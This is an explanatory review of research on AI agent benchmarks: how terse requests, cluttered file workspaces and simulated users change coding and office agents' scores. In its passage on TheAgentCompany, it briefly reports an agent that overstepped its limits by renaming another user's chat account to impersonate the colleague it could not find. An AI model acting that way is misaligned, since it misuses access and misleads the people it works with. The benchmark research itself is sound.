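> Since we upgraded Sphinx, our documentation build stops with a warning about a duplicate glossary term, "mysql". The glossary has one entry for MySQL and another for mysql, and Sphinx should treat them as separate terms. You can reproduce this by putting both entries in a glossary and building the pages with warnings treated as errors. I'm on Linux with Python 3.6 and Sphinx 3.0.

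The short version in RealSWE has one instruction, "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing", followed by the text of the warning. An engineer who read only this could make Sphinx treat the spellings as separate terms, or leave them as one term and just remove the warning. The third sentence of the long version makes clear which fix is wanted.

For the main test, Kim and colleagues gave each task one short version. About three quarters of these versions contain only a problem statement, and the rest also include additional information. This split roughly matches that of the real prompts.

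### What the short requests cost

Seven models, all using the same simple scaffold, attempted every task three times in each wording. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with changes calculated before rounding.

| Model | Original wording | Short wording | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | −8.0 |
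| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | −4.0 |

Every model did worse on the short requests, by 6.4 percentage points on average, or about 14% of its original score. Scores fell 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 points on feature requests. Six of the seven models took more steps on the short requests, but only about 2% more, so they did little extra investigation to make up for the missing information.

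The only change in the order of the models was that MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second. Kim and colleagues found its shift relative to Qwen3.7 Plus statistically significant, but the two scored within about a point of each other under both wordings. The change matters mostly because of price. On the short requests, MiMo V2.5 Pro cost 6.5 cents per task and Qwen3.7 Plus cost 16.1, so a buyer who chose between the two by the original ranking would have paid more than twice as much for no clear benefit.

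None of the seven was among the strongest models of late 2026. Kim and colleagues list GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 as missing, and the successors to those models are stronger still. Evidence from other kinds of work gives little reason to expect stronger models to be better at guessing what a user wants. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), AI-played users reworded 74 web tasks for nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The average share of requirements met fell from 0.689 to 0.441, and every model lost between 28% and 45% of its score. The AI-played users also added wishes of their own, so this fall is not directly comparable with the one in RealSWE. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested agents that write research reports and found that the higher-scoring ones generally lost more points when the question left out details.

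### Which details matter

Kim and colleagues then tested four of the models, two from DeepSeek and two from the MiMo family, removing one type of information at a time. Removing the additional information, the environment and the reproduction steps lowered the share of bugs solved by 1.8 points in total, and none of the three removals caused a statistically significant drop. Removing the desired behaviour as well lowered it by another 8 points. Adding the desired behaviour to other combinations of information raised the share by roughly 6 to 10 points.

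The difference may arise because an agent can look up the software versions itself and can often reproduce a bug by running the code, as the agent working on Django's username bug tried to do. But somebody has to decide the intended behaviour, and the code may not record that decision.

For feature requests, stating the motivation added 3.4 points on average, but much of that came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which gained 7.1. The gains for the other three models were too small to distinguish from chance. Rephrasing a full request in casual language made little difference. The average change in score was 0.0 points for bug fixes and −1.8 for feature requests, and none of the individual changes was significant.

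An earlier study, *Saving SWE-Bench* by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, could not have separated these effects. It also turned benchmark tasks into the kind of messages users write, based on patterns in real developers' interactions, but according to Kim and colleagues, the rewriting changed several properties of a request at once. If a rewritten request is more casual, has no reproduction steps and no longer gives the desired behaviour, any of these changes could explain a lower score, and a developer would not know which one to fix. The later results suggest that the score falls because the desired behaviour is missing.

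The 8 points may still overstate what an ordinary user would gain. Each task in SWE-bench Pro comes with a list of requirements describing the behaviour its tests check. Kim and colleagues merged this list into the request before sorting it, so some of the "desired behaviour" in their long versions is close to a description of the tests. A developer who adds one sentence about what should happen gives the agent less information.

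### Letting the agent ask

A short request would do little harm if the agent asked for whatever was missing. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much asking questions helps. They had GPT-4o shorten the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, cutting code snippets and error messages in particular. Agents then worked under three conditions: with the full text, with the short text, and with the short text plus a simulated user who could answer questions from the full text. In the last condition, the instructions required the agent to ask.

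All six models did significantly better when they asked the simulated user questions than when they didn't, though none matched its own score on the full text. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, reaching 89% of its full-text score, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. These models are old now, and the simulated user was unusually well informed, since it could also tell the agent which files to change.

When the models were not required to ask questions, they almost always went ahead without asking. Similarly, in logs of real sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or objected to its work on about half of their prompts. Users therefore probably supply much of the missing information as corrections, after the agent has done something wrong. A benchmark with one short request and no follow-up leaves out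 these corrections, so it may understate what a developer eventually gets from the agent. It also leaves out the time the developer spends making them.

Requiring an agent to ask the user questions does not always help. When Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its score on the reworded web tasks fell from 0.434 to 0.421. In the main experiment, only 24% of the 609 questions that the nine models asked were about a requirement the user had left out. Missing information alone caused only 17% of the losses from rewording. In 60% of the cases where a rewording lowered the score, the agent had acted on what the user said but got some of it wrong.

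This is compatible with the better results in *Ambig-SWE*, where the researchers made tasks harder by deleting information that the simulated user could supply. In longer exchanges, agents also have to keep track of what they learn. In *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a simulated developer started with a vague request and revealed the rest over several messages. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 26.7% of the tasks this way, compared with 50.7% when it had everything at the start. The two most common causes of failure were ordinary programming errors and forgotten requirements. Kim and colleagues suggest that coding tools should ask targeted questions before starting work. For a bug, the obvious question is what should happen instead, since leaving that out lowered results the most.

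### When the tests check what nobody asked for

Short requests can make a task unfair. If the hidden tests check a detail that is neither stated in the request nor clear from the code, even an excellent engineer can pass only by luck, so the benchmark lacks task validity. Shortening the requests in SWE-bench Verified can bring back the vagueness that its annotators screened out.

In one experiment, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on several versions of 48 tasks. One version omitted the rules about what the agent was allowed to do, such as which records were off limits. Agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs on that version, about as often as with full instructions. But their success rate was 0%, compared with 76.5% with full instructions, because success also required obeying the unstated rules. The agents could not learn the rules by asking, because they received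 no replies. The result is a good reason for users to state their rules, but it can't show which agent has better judgement, since every agent scored zero.

The objection also applies to RealSWE, but less strongly. When a SWE-bench Pro task came with a list of function names and signatures, RealSWE still gave it to the agent, which therefore did not have to guess what the tests would call. But the deleted sentences may sometimes have described behaviour that was impossible to guess, and a careful human would have lost those points too. The average drop of 6.4 points is therefore good evidence that scores depend on wording, but weaker evidence of how often agents disappoint people who write short requests, since some users would have been happy with a fix that failed the tests. Giving the short versions to engineers who know the projects would show how much of the drop is unavoidable.

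Jain, in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, argues that public benchmarks handle vague requests badly because they either reject valid alternative solutions or add artificial requirements to rule them out. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built CursorBench to avoid both problems. The benchmark takes its tasks from Cursor sessions, many on the company's internal code, and matches each request with the code a developer eventually kept. The task descriptions are deliberately short, and AI agents grade the results, which allows more than one right answer. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one CursorBench task that consists of an error trace and the word "fix", and another in which the user blames the wrong part of the program. Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9% on the benchmark.

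A short request is fair when the agent can work out the missing details from the code, or when the grader accepts any reasonable reading. CursorBench aims for the second, but outsiders can't check how well it succeeds because its tasks are private, and the company behind it sells one of the products it compares. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) is more open because it builds its tasks from the public SWE-chat sessions. But Kim and colleagues point out that each request in real sessions comes with a different coding problem, so a low score could be due to vague wording or to hard problems.

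## The files and systems the agent works in

An agent given a vague request has to find the missing details, usually in files, records and messages. Most designers of office benchmarks write a task, pick the few files it needs and give the agent only those. The alternative is to build a workplace first, including old drafts and other people's paperwork, and then set tasks in it. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) compared the two methods on the same tasks. Agents met 76.7% of the marking criteria when an expert had picked their files, and 68.0% when they could see everything an employee would see.

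### What a packed folder gives away

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both supply only the files that a task needs. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Workspace-Bench 1.0* that such tasks resemble answering questions about a few separate documents, because the agent does not have to search for files or filter out irrelevant ones. An agent given nine files can also assume that all nine matter, and they are few enough to read in full. An employee who opens a shared drive may find three versions of a budget and have to work out which one the finance director approved.

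Picking a small set of files for the agent makes a task easier to check and publish. A designer can quickly check nine files for private data and confirm that they contain the answer, while hundreds of files take far longer. The search experiment in the original SWE-bench paper is the nearest earlier test of how picking the files affects scores, but it used public codebases, which have no confidential folders and look the same to everyone who opens them.

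### From office software to cluttered projects

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) sets 175 tasks in one imaginary software start-up. The researchers ran four real open-source programs on their own machines: GitLab for code, ownCloud for documents, Plane for project management and RocketChat for messages. Agents therefore met the ordinary obstacles of office software, such as a welcome pop-up in ownCloud where one scaffold got stuck because it failed to click the "x".

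The company's data came partly from real software projects and partly from co-authors who knew the relevant jobs. A reset returns everything to its starting state, so every agent starts with the same files and systems. The team built much of the company around the tasks. For each task, they worked out which data the company's systems lacked, then imported or invented it. Hua and Lian point out that a company made this way contains what its tasks need but has no history of past operations. The work took 20 people about 3,000 hours over two months, or 17 hours per task. The best agent in the paper ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and completed 30.3% of the tasks, but this 2025 result is too old to describe current models.

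The office also lacked some of the restrictions of a real one. In one run, an agent could not find the person it was supposed to question on RocketChat, so it changed another user's name to that person's, which few firms would let a new employee do.

The clutter in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) is more natural because experts carried out whole projects before anyone wrote a task. Teams of bankers, consultants or lawyers took roles such as partner and associate, with one expert as the client, and worked for five to ten days. They emailed each other, did research, and revised spreadsheets, reports and slides. The files they left behind became the environment. The 33 projects average 166 files each, and each project has 8 to 20 tasks, so most of its files are irrelevant to any given task.

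The agent still gets some help. Web search is off to keep results repeatable, but each project contains every file its tasks require. A request may also name the sources to use. In one task, the agent must calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio using the share price from the valuation model and the earnings from the annual financials of a particular date. The agent still has to find both files.

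Tang and colleagues built larger workspaces for five employees of an internet company, including a logistics manager and a software developer. The workspaces hold 20,476 files of 74 types, or about 4,100 per person. For each of the 388 tasks, experts recorded how the relevant files depend on one another, including which files are later versions of others, because an agent can write a plausible summary from an obsolete draft. The best combination of model and scaffold met nearly 60% of the criteria and the average one met 43.3%, while people working with AI tools met 80.7%. These scores reflect both how hard it is to find the right files and how hard it is to use them. Researchers need to run the same task in two environments to separate these difficulties.

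### A company that exists before its tasks

For that comparison, Hua and Lian rebuilt a pharmaceutical company, PharmaCo, from historical records that a real firm had donated. They rewrote the records so that none matches a real product, filing or person. Three settings determine what an agent can see:

- the revision, which is the version of the company's materials in use
- the date, which determines which events have already happened
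- the seat, which is an employee's position and the permissions that go with it

PharmaCo has six seats, and an employee in quality control can see 775 files. Most of these are on shared drives, while personal and confidential files are open only to certain people. Two tasks with the same settings start from the same files, but changing the date or the seat changes what the agent can see. In a small public company that the researchers built the same way, a quality employee can't see an approval record until the day it takes effect.

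The comparison is valid only if the full view is complete, so the researchers checked it in several ways. They rebuilt the company three times and confirmed that every file was identical. They planted four errors, including a deleted source and a personal file that the employee had no right to see, and their checks caught all four. Two other reviewers then judged whether each employee could see enough evidence to meet each marking criterion. The reviewers agreed on 66 of the 72 criteria, and their review exposed one real gap, which the researchers filled.

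Few firms will donate their archives, so some teams generate a company's history. *AutoBuddy* (2026) describes a program that creates staff with dated roles and access rights, then events and the emails, reports and transactions that go with them. In one example, three training runs finish at an AI laboratory, where a rule allows comparisons only between runs that used the same data. Run B has the lowest error but used more data, so the agent should promote Run A. The program works out this answer from the rule and hides it from the agent, which has to discover what needs doing. In *OfficeTown* (2026), AI models play the staff. Their files accumulate over six simulated months, and the designers then draw tasks from them.

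Designers can generate as many fictional companies as they like, with known right answers and no privacy problems. But the disorder in those companies' files is only as varied as the generator makes it. A real firm's archive may include problems the generator doesn't produce, such as a folder that somebody misnamed years ago.

### Nine files or several hundred

Hua and Lian hired two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, to write tasks based on real events at PharmaCo. The experts wrote their versions separately and then merged them into eight tasks. Each also built a folder for every task by choosing from the company's existing files, but could not add, rename, summarize or reorganize anything. The median folder held nine items. Four of the tasks were set in seats where the employee could see 775 files, and nine items is about 1% of that.

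Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, Grok 4.6 in Cursor's command-line tool and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex each did every task. Each agent made four attempts at each task with all the visible files and two with each expert's folder, for 192 runs in total. The request, the marking criteria and the time limit were the same in both settings. With 72 criteria, three agents and four attempts, each setting had 864 marks.

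The researchers also recorded whether the agent had found the evidence for each criterion. The evidence counted as found only if the agent had read every source in at least one sufficient set, and seeing a file's name in a list was not enough.

The pass rate was 8.7 percentage points higher when agents had the experts' folders than when they had all the files, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 15.6. The share of criteria for which agents found the evidence rose about twice as much, from 72.8% to 90.4%. Agents with all the files opened 28.6 files or records per run, compared with 15.2 for agents with the experts' folders, and made about 11 more tool calls.

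### Where the lost points went

The raw counts show how much the missed evidence explains the lower scores. They differ by a fraction of a point from the percentages above, which come from a statistical model.

| | All visible files | Experts' folders |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence found, criterion passed | 517 | 634 |
| Evidence found, criterion failed | 97 | 133 |
| Evidence not found, criterion passed | 53 | 18 |
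| Evidence not found, criterion failed | 175 | 63 |
| Logs unclear about the evidence | 22 | 16 |
| Total | 864 | 864 |

Leaving aside the few unclear cases, let *e* be the share of criteria for which the agent found the evidence, *f* the pass rate when it found the evidence, and *m* the pass rate when it did not. The overall pass rate is then

*r* = *ef* + (1 − *e*)*m*.

With all the files, *e* is 72.9% (614/842), *f* is 84.2% (517/614) and *m* is 23.2% (53/228), so *r* is 67.7%. With the experts' folders, *f* and *m* are slightly lower, at 82.7% and 22.2%, but *e* rises to 90.4%, so *r* rises to 76.9%.

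The two pass rates, *f* and *m*, are nearly the same in both settings. Only *e* changes much. Suppose that agents with all the files had found the evidence as often as they did in the small folders, but had otherwise performed as before. Their pass rate would have been

0.904 × 0.842 + 0.096 × 0.232 = 78.4%.

That is slightly more than they achieved with the small folders. Conversely, agents with the small folders would have passed 66.3% of the criteria if they had found evidence only as often as agents with all the files did. By either calculation, finding less evidence accounts for the whole difference.

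This calculation doesn't quite prove a cause, because the evidence that agents found wasn't a random sample. Among hundreds of files, they may have found mostly the evidence for easier criteria, in which case 84.2% is too high for the rest. The bias can't be very large, though, since the pass rate barely fell when agents found much more of the evidence in the small folders.

The irrelevant files seem to have done harm by making evidence hard to find, and little harm once an agent had found it. This looks different from the result in DuMateBench, where added clutter lowered most scaffolds' scores by many points, but Niu and colleagues had made that clutter from the task's own files. Most of what a PharmaCo employee can see concerns other matters, and a file about an unrelated product slows an agent down but is less likely to give it a wrong number than an old copy of the right file.

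Finding more information also does not guarantee more finished work. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) set 101 programming assignments in a simulated firm where the requirements were scattered among 26 colleagues and the firm's records. When GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving received the full requirements at the start, they passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests for new behaviour but completed no more assignments. The two leading models completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. The WorkWorlds results also measure criteria met, so the gain of 8.7 points may not mean that agents produced more reports an employer could use without corrections.

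### The task that went the other way

The small folders did not help equally with every task.

| Task | Pass rate, all files | Pass rate, experts' folders | Evidence found, all files | Evidence found, experts' folders | Same files in both folders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier-change audit | 59.4% | 86.5% | 57.4% | 92.6% | Yes |
| Records integrity | 66.7% | 84.3% | 73.8% | 92.4% | No |
| Authority response | 66.7% | 78.0% | 71.0% | 95.8% | No |
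| Stability update | 64.4% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 88.5% | No |
| Qualification sweep | 75.0% | 81.7% | 72.9% | 93.2% | Yes |
| Overwrap position | 68.9% | 73.5% | 76.0% | 92.2% | No |
| Shelf-life assessment | 70.0% | 73.3% | 77.6% | 88.1% | Yes |
| Validation defence | 78.7% | 65.7% | 78.5% | 78.5% | No |

In the validation defence task, agents found the evidence equally often with all the files and with the experts' small folders, but they used it less well with the small folders. When they found it, they passed 92.9% of the criteria with all the files and 78.6% with the experts' folders. Each expert's folder lowered the score, one by 8.3 points and the other by 17.6. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts left out related records that an agent needs to understand the evidence. For example, a test report might contain the right figure while the memo explaining an odd reading is in a different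 folder.

An expert who knows the job well may be especially likely to leave out that memo because they no longer need it. So picking the files can make a task harder as well as easier. One task out of eight is limited evidence, but the errors in both folders were in the same direction.

### Who packs the folder

The two experts' folders raised the overall pass rate by similar amounts, 9.1 and 8.2 points, but the pass rates for a single task differed between the folders by 6.6 points on average. Hua and Lian compare this with the 19.8-point gap between the strongest and weakest agents and conclude that the choice of expert can change a score substantially.

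Their own data make that conclusion doubtful. In the shelf-life task, agents scored 66.7% with one expert's folder, and the average for the two folders was 73.3%, so they must have scored 80.0% with the other. This 13.3-point difference is the largest for any task, yet both experts had picked the same seven files, so it can only come from chance variation between runs. There were just six runs per folder. Averaging the sizes of such differences across tasks gives a figure above zero even if the folders are equally good, because a gain in one task does not cancel a loss in another. The effect of the expert could therefore be well below 6.6 points. A better estimate would compare the difference between folders with the difference between repeated runs in the same folder.

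There is clearer evidence that it matters who assembles the agent's files. For the authority response task, one expert at first left out an excerpt that all 14 criteria depended on. A second check found the omission, and the expert added the file. Without that check, no agent could have met the criteria from the files it had, and the low score would have looked like the agent's failure.

Hua and Lian recommend that designers report how they chose the files and, if possible, test how much scores change when someone else chooses them. Reporting the choice takes almost no effort. The test takes more work, so designers could begin by asking a second expert whether anything is missing.

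### Rankings and gaps

The order of the three agents was the same in both settings, but the distances between them changed.

| Agent | Pass rate, all files | Pass rate, experts' folders | Change in pass rate | Change in evidence found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.5% | 85.8% | +6.2 | +12.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 65.3% | 78.1% | +12.8 | +17.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7% | 66.7% | +6.9 | +22.3 |

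Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points with all the files and by 7.7 with the small folders. More than half of the lead remained when there was little to search through, so Hua and Lian's conclusion that most of Opus's lead comes from being better at finding evidence seems too strong. Judging by the averages above, finding evidence for 10% more of the criteria is worth about 6 points. At that rate, Grok's larger gain in evidence explains about 3 of the 6.5 points by which the gap shrank.

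GPT-5.6 Sol had the most trouble finding evidence among hundreds of files, but its score rose by only 6.9 points in the small folders, where searching was easier. It presumably made more mistakes with what it read. As a result, Grok's lead over it roughly doubled in the small folders, from under 6 points to more than 11. The best agent also changed in three of the eight tasks, although each of these comparisons is based on 20 to 56 marks per agent in each setting.

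A firm that wants only the best of these three agents would choose Claude Opus 5 on either set of scores. If price also matters, the setting makes a difference. A firm whose staff will select the files for each job can reasonably use the scores for small folders, where Grok comes fairly close. A firm that plans to connect an agent to its shared drive should use the other set of scores.

### How far the result reaches

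The experiment covers eight tasks at one company. Pharmaceutical work involves unusually long documents, and the gap could be smaller at a firm with short, well-named files. The result does not depend on any one task, since leaving out each in turn gave differences between 6.4 and 11.8 points. But the interval is wide, from 1.0 to 15.6, so the true effect could be slight or very large.

The experts also picked very small folders, and nobody knows how the agents would perform with a folder of fifty files. A folder that size might include the related records that the validation task seems to have needed and still be easy to search. Newer models may also search better than the three in the experiment.

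GPT-5.6 Sol graded most of the criteria and was also one of the agents tested. Experts checked 240 of the grades and agreed with 93.8% of them. The grader was not told which setting each piece of work came from, and the main result compares each agent with itself across settings, so any bias towards particular agents should largely cancel out there. It could still affect the differences between agents.

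Repeating the experiment elsewhere would be expensive. The eight tasks cost about $18,000, including about $13,000 for 110 hours of the experts' time. PharmaCo remains private, but the researchers released their detailed results and a fictional sample company that others can build on.

### Workdays that change while the agent works

No one sends an email or edits a shared file at PharmaCo while an agent is working. Hua and Lian left out such events because differences in their timing would have made the two settings hard to compare.

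*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests how an agent handles changes that happen while it works. The benchmark has 56 simulated companies, each with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent works one nine-hour day in each company, where it has routine duties and also has to move forward a project that involves several departments. The agent needs colleagues to complete some parts of the project, so if it makes its requests late in the day, it may not get the results in time. New events arrive during the day, and the agent has to rearrange its work without losing track of what it had already started.

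Programs check the business results, the deadlines and a list of prohibited actions. The agent passes a day only if it meets every responsibility and takes none of the prohibited actions. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 39 of the 56 days (69.6%) and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 31 (55.4%). Thirteen of the 18 models passed fewer than 20% of the days.

One missed duty fails the whole day, just as one failed check fails Alibaba.com's purchasing task, so the low-scoring models may still do most of a day's work correctly. The score for whole days is the right one for an employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised all day, but these models could be more useful than their scores suggest to an employer who has to check everything anyway.

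The overall scores do not show how much of the difficulty comes from interruptions. An experiment like the one at PharmaCo could measure this by running the same day twice, once with the events arriving over nine hours and once with all of them in the inbox at the start.

A simulated day also needs a rule for how time passes. In most agent benchmarks, the simulated world pauses while the agent thinks. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) advances the clock by 30 simulated seconds per turn, whichever model is running, so a slow server can't cause a missed deadline. The drawback is that a long deliberation takes no more simulated time than a one-line reply, so an agent can think for several minutes before answering an urgent message without penalty.

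### What these workplaces leave out

Even a full workspace contains the information the agent needs. Vidgen and colleagues made sure that each project included every necessary file, and Hua and Lian filled the one gap their reviewers found. Fair marking requires this, but employees often search for a document that nobody wrote, and have to decide when to stop looking and how to proceed without it. A designer could test how agents handle this by deliberately removing a file and giving credit to an agent that reports it missing.

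The agents also start each task with no memory of the workplace. An employee who has spent three years in quality control can see the same 775 files as the agent, but already knows where the current protocol is and which colleague labels folders badly. An agent with full access is therefore more like an employee on the first day of the job, and searching may look harder than it would be for an agent that kept useful notes from earlier tasks. In CoworkerBench, the agent's instructions state that it has no memory of earlier sessions and that the files at its desk are somebody else's record.

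The consequences of an agent's actions seldom last, either. At PharmaCo, every run starts from the same date, and in ORGWorld, each workday takes place in a different company. An agent that saves a report under the wrong name never has to look for it the next morning. Resets keep the comparison between agents fair, but they hide how such mistakes build up over time. To measure this, a benchmark would have to let an agent's mistakes carry over into its later tasks, and two agents would then no longer face the same workplace.

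Simulated colleagues are simpler than real ones. According to Barres and colleagues, those in ORGWorld follow written scripts, and none has aims that conflict with the agent's. Benchmarks usually include very little from outside the company. APEX-Agents, for example, has no web search. Using live websites creates other problems.

Much work also leaves no files. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who reported spending only 47% of their time on core activities. The rest went to meetings, other communication, administration, learning and time they considered unproductive. If a client mentions over lunch that the budget has halved and nobody writes it down, an agent with access to every file in the company still won't have that information.

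## Simulated users and colleagues

An agent could learn about that halved budget by asking the client, but only if the benchmark includes one. Hiring people to play the client in every run is slow, and no two would behave the same way, so most designers use a simulated user instead. Newer benchmarks such as *T1-Bench* (2026) still do this so that a test can run without a person present.

### How τ-bench works

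In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from the AI company Sierra, the agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each with four parts:

- a script that only the simulated customer sees
- a policy that the agent must follow, such as getting the customer's confirmation before it changes an order
- tools for looking up and changing records of customers, orders and products
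- a check of the database once the conversation is over

In one retail script, the customer, Yusuf Rossi, wants to exchange two items from an order. He wants a similar keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home instead of Apple HomeKit. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with a coloured backlight, he would rather exchange only the thermostat. The agent starts without this information and has to get it by talking to him.

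The grader compares the final database with the one correct result and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer was supposed to receive. If the shop lacks the right keyboard and the agent sends one without a backlight, the agent fails, even if the simulated customer agreed to it.

The simulated customer's wording varies from run to run, so Yao and colleagues also report pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at a task. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would succeed in all eight attempts only 43% of the time.

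### One return, two customers

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave τ-bench's scripts to people and kept the agent, tasks and grader the same. In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier.

When GPT-4o played the customer, it greeted the agent, asked to return the purifier and explained that it wasn't working well. The agent asked for a name and ZIP code, plus the order number if the customer had it. GPT-4o gave its name and ZIP code in full sentences and said it did not remember the order number. The agent found the order at once. In its third message, GPT-4o confirmed that it wanted to return only the purifier, repeated the order number, chose PayPal for the refund and thanked the agent.

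The person also began by asking to return the purifier. When the agent asked for the same details, the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The identity check failed and the agent asked again, so the person tried a username with the ZIP code. When the agent asked them to identify the order, the person wrote "I am not sure". This conversation took eight turns instead of three, and the agent had to recover from a failed check and help a customer who gave very little information.

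### 31 simulators and 451 people

Zhou and colleagues picked that pair to illustrate a pattern in a much larger study. They recruited 451 US adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Three people played the customer in each of the 165 tasks, with an agent running on GPT-5.2, and then 31 AI models played the same customers.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Known faults in τ-bench, including tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, affect the exact figures, but the tasks were the same for people and simulators.

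The simulated customers also wrote differently. The table compares GPT-4o's messages with people's.

| Share of customer messages that | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| contain a polite expression such as "please" | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| propose a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

The last row partly reflects how simulators respond to an agent's mistakes. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The human user typed "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologized and told the agent to add three bags to the reservation, even though the agent had just said it was for a different trip.

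Simulators also gave the agent higher ratings than people did. GPT-5.1 rated it 1.11 points more human-like, on a scale with only three steps, and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again. It was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the agent had completed the task. These ratings don't affect τ-bench scores, which depend on the database, but they would inflate scores on any benchmark where the simulated user grades the agent.

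Zhou and colleagues scored how closely simulated users resemble people on an index from 0 to 100. The index averages six measures: four of behaviour, one of ratings and one of the agent's success rates. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

### Errors in both directions

The choice of simulator alone can change an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a GPT-4o agent on all 115 retail tasks with four models as the customer. The agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company could therefore raise its agent's score by almost 9 points by changing the model that plays the customer.

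Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person did four tasks from a set of 18. To build the set, the researchers had GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times per task, then chose three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five.

The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with Americans, compared with 50% in the simulated runs. A gap of 5 points seems fairly harmless, but larger errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On the tasks that had always failed in simulation, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of people. On those that had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0%. The researchers measured this with a calibration error,

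*C* = Σ *wᵢ* |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|,

where *hᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the success rates with people and with the simulator at difficulty level *i*, and *wᵢ* is that level's share of the human conversations. For Americans, *C* was 15.1 points.

Some of the error on the hardest tasks would appear even with a perfect simulator. These tasks were in the set because they had failed five times, and a task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 33%). Running the same simulator again would probably have produced some successes too. Chance is a weaker explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, though that result comes from just three tasks.

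### Differences between groups of speakers

The US participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak.

| Group | Age | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, AAVE | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| US, Standard American English | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
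| US, AAVE | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| US, Standard American English | 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE | 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of the Standard American English group and 39.4% of the AAVE group. The difference remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people over 55, but that age group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The differences between countries were not significant.

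The cause is unclear. Participants described their own dialect, and dialect was correlated with race in the sample, so the study can't show that the dialect itself confused the agent. The two groups' messages were similar in length, politeness and how often they contained questions. Whatever the cause, a benchmark with one standard simulated customer produces a single score, so it would not reveal that the agent served one group worse than another.

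### Whose mistake was it?

Zhou and colleagues argue that simulators put agents in an "easy mode" by volunteering information, cooperating through errors and never getting really frustrated. That is probably part of the explanation, but people also make mistakes when they play the customer. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They judged the customer alone responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators, and the agent alone responsible for 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively.

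Some of the customers' mistakes, such as ambiguous answers, are ones that agents have to handle at work. Others happen only because participants are following a script. A participant who overlooks a line may ask for the wrong item and receive it, and the database check then counts a failure. Real customers can be vague or change their minds, but they have no script to misread. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the database check had marked as failures. The 63.6% success rate may therefore underestimate how well the agent would do with real customers, and the simulators' scores may be less inflated than they look.

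### Simulators that break the script

Simulators don't always follow their instructions either. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, tested seven simulators on 375 tasks from newer versions of τ-bench, covering telecoms, airlines, retail and banking. The agent always ran on GPT-5.5. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria based on the customer's private instructions, and a second model checked them. A simulator counted as following its instructions only if it met every applicable criterion.

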